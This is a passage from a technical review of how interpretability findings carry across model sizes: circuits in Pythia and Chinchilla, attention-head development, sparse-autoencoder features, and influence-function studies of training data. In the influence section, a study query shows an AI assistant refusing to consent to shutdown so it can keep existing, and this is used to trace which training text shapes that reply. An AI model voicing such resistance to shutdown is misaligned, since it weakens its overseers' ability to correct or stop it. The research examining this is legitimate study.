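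To see whether models of other sizes used the same steps, Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from ablating the expected heads at each step and divided it by the damage from ablating every head that could affect the next step. A score of 60%, for example, would mean that ablating the inhibition heads' input to the name movers did 60% as much damage as ablating all earlier heads' input to them. Scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step. The algorithm found in Pythia-160M would therefore have broadly described a model 17 times larger.

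The match is imperfect because the larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names and are absent from the 160M circuit. With a score of 60%, other components could also contribute substantially, possibly including steps that the small model lacks. The 70M model never learns the task, so studying it would have revealed nothing about the algorithm.

Heads that do the same thing in different model families can have opposite effects on a task. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads make the model worse at naming the recipient because they lower the score of the correct name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads help by suppressing the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. Someone who summarized the GPT-2 finding as "these heads hurt performance" and applied it to Pythia would have been wrong.

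Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can do, and they caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. They tracked the full algorithm for only one of their four tasks, and all their models came from one family.

### A task that only the large model can do

Some behaviours don't appear in small models, so they can't be compared across sizes. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. On a standard exam-style benchmark with four options per question, it picked the right letter 68% of the time. Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing.

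The 7B model struggled partly because of the multiple-choice format. It reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of its answer instead of the letter, so it seemed to know some answers but couldn't match them to labels. On an artificial test that required only matching an option to its letter, the 70B model was again the only one to beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

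This study therefore tests whether methods developed on small models work on a large one, rather than whether a mechanism carries over. One of these methods relies on the fact that every component adds its output to the residual stream. If $f(p)$ is a component's output on prompt $p$, its direct effect on the logits of the four letters is

$$\Delta(p)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\,W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

Here $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the part of the unembedding for the letters A to D, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. The researchers then subtracted the average over the four letters, which leaves only what favours one letter over the others.

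Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP block, or 5,200 components in total. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activity of all 45 from a prompt with a different answer, they recovered almost all of the model's performance on that answer. Methods previously used on GPT-2 small therefore also found a small set of important components in a model over 500 times its size.

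These 45 components are only the end of the circuit. Components that act only through later ones have no direct effect on the logits, so this method cannot find them. Direct effect was also an imperfect guide to overall importance. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for reasons the team could not explain. Another head, in layer 24, mattered mostly because it supplied information to later heads.

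Lieberum and colleagues had less success explaining what the heads compute. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it into the prediction, much as name movers do with names. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions without hurting performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third option". But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

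The explanation came from one kind of prompt and partly failed on another. That could equally happen in a small model, so the failure is not evidence that size matters. The study had no small model that could do the task, so it cannot show whether the heads' features are harder to describe in a large one.

### When the heads form

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on previous-token heads. He chose them because they are simple and useful enough to be likely in almost any language model. He compared nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), or 36 models in all, at 16 checkpoints. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and each head received the score

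$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to the previous token when processing token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 0.8 means that the head gives an average of 80% of its attention to the previous token. For each model and checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head.

This score rose sharply around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. Over training, the average correlation between scores was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

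These correlations make the schedules look more alike than the data can support. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when the scores are mostly low. Any two models whose scores stay low during that period and are high later will correlate strongly, even if one model's scores rise at step 2,000 and the other's at step 5,000. There is good evidence that all these models develop the heads early in training, but the checkpoints are too sparse to compare the exact timing.

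In larger models, previous-token attention consistently started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The earlier start is notable because larger Pythia models train with lower learning rates, which would normally slow them down. The higher peak is harder to interpret because Trott used only the best head in each model. Pythia-410M has eight times as many heads as Pythia-70M, so its best head would probably score higher even if its typical head were no better.

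Trott calculated how far the average trajectory for each model size was from those of the other sizes, relative to the spread among that size's own seeds. This ratio was 11.4 for the 14M model and between 2.4 and 4.0 for the other three. The 14M seeds agreed closely with one another but not with the larger models, so repeating an experiment on more seeds of a very small model can make a result look more general than it is.

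Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test whether the heads affect predictions. Tigges and colleagues provide some of that evidence, because they scored only heads that were part of a task's circuit. In most Pythia models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the period when the models learned to name the recipient.

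Pythia models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at a speed closer to that of Pythia-160M. The largest models were trained with lower learning rates, which may be part of the reason.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are needed most often in the training text. All Pythia models train on the same text, so they would learn common skills at similar times whatever their size. If this is right, when a model learns each skill depends mostly on the data, and a family trained on different data could learn skills at different times. Neither study can test this because both used only Pythia.

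### Where the heads are

Location is less consistent than timing, even between models that differ only in random seed. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, Trott found only a weak tendency for these heads to be near the middle of the network. The results on location changed when he measured previous-token attention relative to the attention each token gives itself, but the developmental results did not.

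Heads can also change function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. For most of training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), was head 9 in layer 5. Near the end, head 0 in layer 11 replaced it. Performance on the tasks remained stable throughout.

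The algorithm for naming the recipient also persisted through these changes, so a description such as "name movers copy the recipient's name" is much more durable than "head 6 in layer 4 is a name mover". Tigges and colleagues showed the individual swaps only in Pythia-160M, but they found that a circuit's components changed less from checkpoint to checkpoint in larger models. This suggests that head locations are least reliable in the smallest models.

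Relative position was more consistent in the four Qwen models that Bhardia and colleagues tested on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" The most important head was between 61% and 67% of the way through each model, though its layer number didn't follow model size. The best guess for an untested Qwen model would be a layer a little under two-thirds of the way through.

That guess would be misleading for other families. In Llama 3 8B, the residual stream separates "yes" prompts from "no" prompts at layer 13 of 32, or 41% of the way through. In Gemma 2 9B, partial separation begins at layer 18 of 42, or 43%. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-7B is almost as large as the Llama model but follows the same pattern as the other Qwen models. Training could explain it, because the Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned and the Qwen models apparently were not.

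Bhardia and colleagues also looked for relational correspondence by tracing which heads feed the important ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in layer 20 affects the answer through both of the top heads in layer 24. One of these contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B branches similarly, with a head in layer 15 that feeds two heads in layer 17.

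The researchers conclude that all four Qwen models share this structure, but the evidence is much weaker for two of them. On a scale where 1 means that an intervention fully restores the "yes" answer, the strongest connection scores 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B also has just one top head, so it does not have the same fork. The researchers did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because no small group of heads stood out clearly enough.

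### How large the effect is

Numerical results transfer worst, partly because they depend on details of the experiment. The same two heads in Qwen2.5-3B matter most whether the numbers in the question have two, four or eight digits, but the top head's score rises from 0.27 to 0.37 to 0.47 as the numbers get longer. The top scores of three Qwen models on four-digit numbers vary less, from 0.32 to 0.37. A difference of 0.05 between a small and a large model would therefore mean little unless it held for several kinds of prompt.

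Tigges and colleagues report that larger Pythia models have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the task. There are only six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, so a correlation of 0.60 could easily occur by chance. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

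Even if circuits grow with model size, their share of the model could still fall, because the total number of attention heads and MLP blocks rises from 54 in Pythia-70M to 1,056 in Pythia-2.8B.

Rankings seem to be more robust than the values behind them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how the features of sparse autoencoders respond to the same sentence in different languages and scripts. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each. The overlap between two sets of active features $F$ and $F'$ is their Jaccard index:

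$$J=\frac{|F\cap F'|}{|F\cup F'|}$$

If two sentences each activate 20 features and share 10 of them, their overlap is 10 out of 30, or 0.33.

In Gemma 3 27B, the average overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in those languages. The 1B and 12B models also had more overlap across scripts than across languages, and more between sentences with the same meaning than between unrelated ones, though the 1B results were noisier.

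Llama 3.1 8B gave the same ordering, but with lower values throughout. Changing the script left an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B. At least part of this gap may come from the autoencoders. Llama's had twice as many features, were trained with a different method and allowed more features to be active at once. Overlaps also fell when Karne used a larger autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B itself. The tokenizers differed too, so the gap does not show that Llama separates the scripts more.

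The ordering is also a fairly loose correspondence, because Karne compared overall patterns and did not match individual features between models. The 1B and 27B models could have the same ordering but very different features.

A feature's label can fail even within one model. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature automatically labelled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In layer 53 of 62, features that had labels about content and were active in both English and Russian were inactive in 26% of cases in Latin-script Serbian and 35% in Cyrillic. In layer 16, both rates were about 21%. The gap between scripts also grew with depth in the 1B and 12B models. Karne did not test the labels in Llama.

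Some of these failures come from the labels rather than the features. In a manual check of 60 missed cases, the concept in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the features responded to something their labels did not mention.

Magnitude can also change steadily with model size and then break the pattern for an unrelated reason. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied how models assemble words from the fragments that tokenizers produce. In one example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". By the first layer, the activity at "ay" already represents "Lay", and by the fifth, the activity at "la" represents the whole name.

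The test for this is to copy the activity at a fragment into a separate prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever it is given. If the model then writes the word or part-word, the researchers count it as assembled. They used these successes to choose new vocabulary entries, and measured the resulting saving in tokens:

$$\text{token reduction}=1-\frac{\text{tokens with the expanded vocabulary}}{\text{tokens with the original vocabulary}}$$

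Shortening a text from 1,000 tokens to 700 is a 30% reduction. A model that assembles more words provides more entries, so a larger reduction is an indirect sign of better assembly.

Mehta and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, in Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese. Tokenizers split all four languages into many fragments. Token reduction increased with model size, except at 4B.

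The general increase may overstate how much assembly improves. The test counts a success if it works at any layer, so models with more layers have more chances to pass, as the researchers acknowledge. A larger model may also be better at repeating a word from copied activity, even if it assembled the word no better.

Mehta and colleagues suspect that the 4B model tends to generate the tokens that introduce step-by-step reasoning, which would interfere with the test, but they did not check this. If they are right, the model may assemble words as well as expected for its size, but start reasoning when it should be repeating them.

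## Influential training data in models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters

The training examples that influence a behaviour may also change as models get larger. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores, a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, for four research models from the AI company Anthropic with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. The study is still the main source on how influential data changes with model size, although only part of it compares sizes.

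### The influence function

Training looks for the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise $J(\theta)$, the average loss over all $N$ training sequences. Suppose one sequence $z_m$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights then become

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)$$

where $L(z_m,\theta)$ is the loss on that sequence. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

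$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

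This describes how the weights move. To find the effect on a behaviour, Grosse and colleagues chose a prompt and a completion, which together they call a query, and let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on the query is

$$I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

A positive score means that extra weight on $z_m$ makes the completion more likely.

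Without $H^{-1}$, this would be a dot product of two gradients, which would take much less computation. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. For example, a model might have two weights, with the loss curving 100 times more sharply along the first than along the second. Suppose one training sequence pushes only on the first weight, another pushes equally hard on only the second, and equal changes to either weight would improve the query's loss equally. The dot product rates the two sequences the same, but the influence function rates the second 100 times higher because the same push moves the second weight 100 times as far.

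The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point. Real training stops earlier, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated a related quantity called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes where the finished weights $\theta^s$ would move under the objective

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

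The term $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training sequence $i$ has moved from its original value. The first and last terms keep the model near its current state, while the middle term pulls it towards $z_m$. The same steps as before lead to the same formula, with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to the Hessian, and the small positive number $\lambda$ guarantees that $G+\lambda I$ has an inverse.

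A score therefore estimates how a small change would affect a finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect such estimates to miss some of what happens during training, including the formation of complex circuits.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 810 million weights has about $6.6\times10^{17}$ entries, far too many to store, so Grosse and colleagues approximated the matrix using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

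The simpler method it builds on, K-FAC, treats the weight matrices of a model as independent of one another, so that each has its own block of $G$. Within a block, the gradient for one weight at one token is the activity entering that weight times the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, which gives

$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S$$

The matrix $A$ holds the average product of every pair of inputs to layer $\ell$, and $S$ holds the same for the output gradients. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of the large one. For example, the matrix that feeds the neurons in a layer of Pythia-160M has 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million. Its full block of $G$ would have 5.6 trillion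 entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million.

Inputs and output gradients are not really independent, and neither are the tokens in a sequence. EK-FAC corrects for part of this. It keeps the axes that K-FAC finds, which are the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ of the two small matrices, but measures afresh how much the gradients vary along each axis:

$$G_\ell\approx(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top$$

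Since $\Lambda$ is diagonal, inverting $G_\ell+\lambda I$ only requires dividing by $\Lambda_{ii}+\lambda$ along each axis.

Grosse and colleagues did this for the MLP weights alone and treated the attention weights as fixed. They may have lost some information as a result. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that middle attention layers gave better influence estimates than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. Later researchers have also estimated influence on single attention heads.

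The other step that required heavy computation was calculating the gradients of the training sequences. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model. One shortcut was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is a poor way to look for abstract influence because it discards sequences that express the same theme in different words. For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They compressed the query gradients so that they could hold hundreds in memory and compute each training gradient only once. The compression barely changed the scores in the 52B model.

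### The accuracy check at 810 million parameters

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's accuracy on five queries and 500 training sequences by calculating the PBRF more directly, running many steps of an optimiser on its objective. In the 810M model, EK-FAC agreed with the result about as well as LiSSA, an older iterative method that often needs thousands of steps per query. Both did better than the plain dot product. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by the dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

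This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF, but Grosse and colleagues did not test whether the PBRF predicts the result of retraining the model. They also checked the approximation only on the smallest of the four models. To save memory, they split each block of $G$ into smaller blocks for the largest models, so comparing the 810M and 52B models also means comparing two versions of the estimator.

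### How much of the influence the top sequences hold

In the 22B model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If every sequence had the same influence, any 1% of them would account for 1% of the total. By this measure, influence is concentrated, but 1% of a scan of 5 million sequences is still 50,000.

Grosse and colleagues call the measure very crude and suspect that it understates how concentrated the influence is. Many sequences probably raise or lower the completion's probability slightly, more or less at random, and these effects largely cancel. The measure counts only positive scores, so its total includes the small increases but not the decreases that would offset them, which makes the top sequences' share look smaller.

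The absolute scores are small. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52B model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A completion of several sentences is initially so unlikely that a few increases of this size would not make it probable, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many sequences rather than a handful.

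The study included both the 810M and 22B models but reported the top 1% shares only for the 22B model, so it does not show whether influence is more or less concentrated in the 810M model.

### What the tail exponent implies

Grosse and colleagues also fitted curves to the 500 highest scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences, which is the top 0.01%. A power law fitted best for most queries, ahead of six alternatives such as the exponential distribution. They show the fits for the 52B model and say that the smaller models follow the same pattern, but they do not compare the exponents by size. They give the power law as

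$$P(X\le x)=1-\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

This makes $\alpha$ the exponent of the survival function, the probability that a score exceeds $x$. Such a distribution has infinite variance only if $\alpha$ is 2 or less. But Grosse and colleagues also write that the $n$th moment is infinite when $\alpha$ is less than $n+1$, and conclude that the standard deviation is infinite for three queries with $\alpha$ between 2.1 and 2.57. This contradicts the formula, though it would be correct if $\alpha$ were the exponent of the probability density, which is 1 higher than the survival exponent.

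The difference has a large effect on concentration. Let $a$ be the survival exponent. The top share $p$ of sequences are those with scores above $x_p=x_{\min}\,p^{-1/a}$, and their share of the total influence is

$$\frac{\int_{x_p}^{\infty}x\cdot x^{-a-1}\,dx}{\int_{x_{\min}}^{\infty}x\cdot x^{-a-1}\,dx}=\left(\frac{x_p}{x_{\min}}\right)^{1-a}=p^{\,1-1/a}$$

If the published $\alpha$ is the survival exponent, then $a=\alpha$. If it is the density exponent, then $a=\alpha-1$.

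| Query | Published α | Share of top 1% if α is the survival exponent | Share of top 1% if α is the density exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips_large | 2.10 | 9% | 66% |
| shutdown | 2.28 | 8% | 37% |
| water | 2.57 | 6% | 19% |

These shares are only illustrative, because they assume that one power law describes every positive score, and the researchers fitted only the top 0.01%. The measured range of 12% to 52% is closer to the last column, which weakly suggests that $\alpha$ is the density exponent. But the measurements come from the 22B model and the fits from the 52B model.

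The exponent also affects how influential the sequences missed by the scan could be. In a power law, the highest score in a sample typically grows with the sample size to the power of $1/a$. If the full training set were 100 times larger than the scan and the tail kept its shape, the highest score for "paperclips_large" would be about 9 times higher on the first reading and 66 times higher on the second. On the second reading, a few sequences outside the scan could be very influential, which would weaken the conclusion that no handful of sequences accounts for a response. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than those they found.

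### From shared words to shared themes

The clearest change with size was in the kind of training text that influenced the model. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". In the 810M model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another about a government with "no right to continue existing". In the 52B model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

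Several other queries gave similar results. The scores in the table are for the sequences that Grosse and colleagues chose to display.

| Query | Example from the 810M model | Score | Example from the 52B model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trade": whether an AI should trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that includes "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Advice on designing the goals of AI agents | 0.126 |
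| Joke answer about Canada's prime minister | News about the rock band Nickelback | 2.570 | Political satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
| Arithmetic problem about selling clips | Legal text about clips on a lift | 0.411 | Explanation of a puzzle about averages | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with disguised variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search code in Java | 0.015 |
| How economists measure inflation | Notes on the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Questions on GDP and price indexes | 0.055 |

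Inflation is the exception because the small model's example is as relevant as the large model's. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues found that for simple factual queries in general, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size.

The exception suggests that the change may depend partly on how hard the query is for the model. Many of the completions came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models studied. The 810M model would probably never have written that reply about shutdown, and when most of a text is unpredictable to a model, the most helpful training sequences may mainly be those that contain the text's unusual phrases. A fairer test would give each model completions it is likely to produce. If the most influential sequences for the small model still mainly shared words with the query, that would be much stronger evidence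 that small models generalise less abstractly.

Using a single text as the query may also favour word overlap, whatever the size of the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the gradient of one text depends heavily on its wording. Instead of computing influence on the text's log-probability, they computed it on the strength of an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". They tested the method on 7B and 8B models fine-tuned on data that was half harmful or incorrect. In the 7B model, removing the sequences with the highest concept scores and retraining reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Grosse and colleagues used the same queries for the 810M and 52B models, so this bias cannot fully explain the difference between them. But because of it, a list of word matches from a small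 model is poor evidence that the model does not represent the theme.

Grosse and colleagues also excluded from their examples some sequences that got nearly all their influence from a few tokens, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant. For each sequence, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values, and marked the sequence as spurious if the result was above two-thirds. This ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do, so the rule removes sequences in which one or two tokens dominate. The researchers do not know whether such sequences reflect errors in the estimates or genuine influence. If the influence is genuine, excluding them makes all the models look somewhat more abstract than they are.

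Of these comparisons, only the cross-lingual experiment shows all four sizes side by side. Grosse and colleagues took each model's ten most influential English sequences for two English queries, "shutdown" and "water". They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and calculated the influence of the same sequences on the translations. The influence was negligible in the 810M model and increased gradually with model size. The trend is convincing for these two queries, but it is not independent of the other results, because sequences that matter only for the English words they share with a query will lose their influence when the query is in Korean.

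In the 52B model, influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average. The influence of the most abstract examples came mainly from the middle layers, while influence in the lower and upper layers was tied more closely to exact wording.

The generalisation is also surprisingly limited by the order of phrases. Training sequences had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

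### Lower scores in the largest model

In all five pairs in the table, the score is lower in the 52B model, by a factor of 2 to 27. For the "trade" query, adding the displayed sequence would nearly double the probability of the completion in the 810M model but raise it by only 13% in the 52B model.

These numbers do not establish a scaling law, because Grosse and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate what kind of text is influential, and the examples do not all have the same rank. For the arithmetic problem, they skipped five sequences from the 810M model that repeated irrelevant tokens, and showed the second sequence from the 52B model instead of the first. The binary search example from the 52B model ranked third. The pairs also leave out the two models in between.

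Scores would plausibly fall with size because a larger model probably already gives the completion a higher probability, which leaves less for one more sequence to add. But lower scores would not mean that influence is less concentrated. If every score fell to a fifth of its value, the top 1% of sequences would hold the same share of the total as before.

### Measurements of concentration since 2023

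Two studies from 2026 compare several model sizes, but neither shows how concentration changes with size.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, come closest. They trained models with 286 million, 537 million, 897 million and 1.38 billion parameters and estimated influence without using gradients of the weights. For each of many overlapping subsets of the training data, their method learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the effect of training on that subset. They apply each adjustment to a query and record the change in loss. If $y$ is the list of changes and $M$ records which sequence is in which subset, they find the individual scores $w$ by solving

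$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

In all four models, the typical query had between 53 and 56 sequences with a score above zero, and the top 10% of sequences held all the influence. The method would have found a short list even if thousands of sequences had mattered, so this result is not evidence that influence is extremely concentrated regardless of model size. The second term of the formula penalises every nonzero score, which forces most scores to zero. The solution also never needs more nonzero scores than there are subsets, and Dagli and colleagues used at most 1,000 subsets for up to 11.4 million sequences.

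The same measure also varied greatly between datasets when model size was fixed. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on four datasets, and the top 10% of examples accounted for between 18% and 90% of the influence. The lowest figure came from a dataset they divided into only 5 subsets, compared with 100 for the others, so the method's settings may partly explain the variation.

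Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They did not use queries. Instead, they measured how far each training step moved the weights towards their final values:

$$\text{contribution}=\lVert\theta^\star-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^\star-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

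Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights before the step and $\theta^\star$ denotes the weights at the end of training. They split the contribution of each step among its training examples, using 1,000 examples from each interval between public checkpoints. For most of the first half of the 1.4B model's training, at most about 1% of examples moved the weights away from their final values, but 8% to 10% did so near the end. Literature contributed more early on, and science and technology contributed more later. This pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and random seeds.

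The result suggests that kinds of text matter in the same general order in large models as in small ones. It does not show how few examples account for a given behaviour, because an example can move the weights a long way without affecting that behaviour. The approximation is also weaker for the early stages of training. In the 70M model, its correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 early and 0.95 late.

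The Pythia models would suit the missing measurement because they were all trained on the same public text. Researchers could score the influence of the same few million sequences in each model, using queries that even the smallest model can complete, and report the share of total influence that comes from the top 1% of sequences.

### How far to trust influence estimates

All these measurements depend on scores that may not match the effect of changing the data and retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* on the two smaller GPT-2 designs, trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data, then removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained a second model on the rest. They then looked for test sentences that the first model judged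 correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences must have caused these differences, so a good scoring method should rank them highly. They also did this for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

The sequences that the influence methods ranked highly were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property in question. The property, model scale and method all affected how often the sequences had it and how the others were relevant. One of the three methods was K-FAC, which the researchers used without Grosse and colleagues' eigenvalue correction because it had not clearly improved their results.

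The problem also occurs in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another 2025 study, by Chang and colleagues, an influence method was worse than keyword search at finding passages that stated a fact. According to Nishida and colleagues, the same study found that the gap between influential passages and fact-stating ones narrows with scale. If so, the most influential passages are easier to interpret in a large model than in a small one.

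A passage can influence a factual answer without stating the fact, for instance by making "Warsaw" a more likely answer to any question about Poland. A low retrieval rate is therefore weaker evidence against influence functions than a failure to predict the effect of retraining.

Dagli and colleagues measured that more directly by comparing the predicted effects of subsets of the data with the losses of models trained on those subsets, using 500 test texts. A perfect ranking would give a correlation of 1. Their own method scored between 0.16 and 0.18 at the four sizes, LoGRA, a method based on influence functions, scored between 0.11 and 0.13, and simple word matching scored between 0.08 and 0.10. They did not test EK-FAC. They write that LoGRA was too slow to finish on the 1.38B model, although their table includes a score for it at that size.

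A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranking. The test itself may cause some of the shortfall, because removing a subset can change the loss less than a new random seed does, and no method could predict that noise. The scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size, but the largest of these models is only slightly larger than the smallest that Grosse and colleagues studied. Predicting the effect of replacing the entire training mix seems easier. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model across different mixes.

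Methods also disagree about which training examples matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models from three families. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well on how to rank training examples. Agreement between different kinds was low and depended on the task, but it was similar across model families and sizes.

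## The training data behind induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters

Grosse and colleagues scored training text by its effect on a whole completion, so their results do not show which text produced a particular part of the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (ICML 2026), Chen, Luo and Pan traced training text to individual attention heads in the four smallest Pythia models. They then retrained the models on altered data to test whether the text had the effect their scores predicted.

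### Influence on a single head

Their method makes two changes to the influence function. A probe function $f_{\mathrm{probe}}$, which measures how well the head does its job, takes the place of the log-probability of a completion. The gradients cover only the head's own weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{sub}}$:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{sub}}}L(z)^\top\,\hat H_{\theta_{\mathrm{sub}}}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{sub}}}f_{\mathrm{probe}}$$

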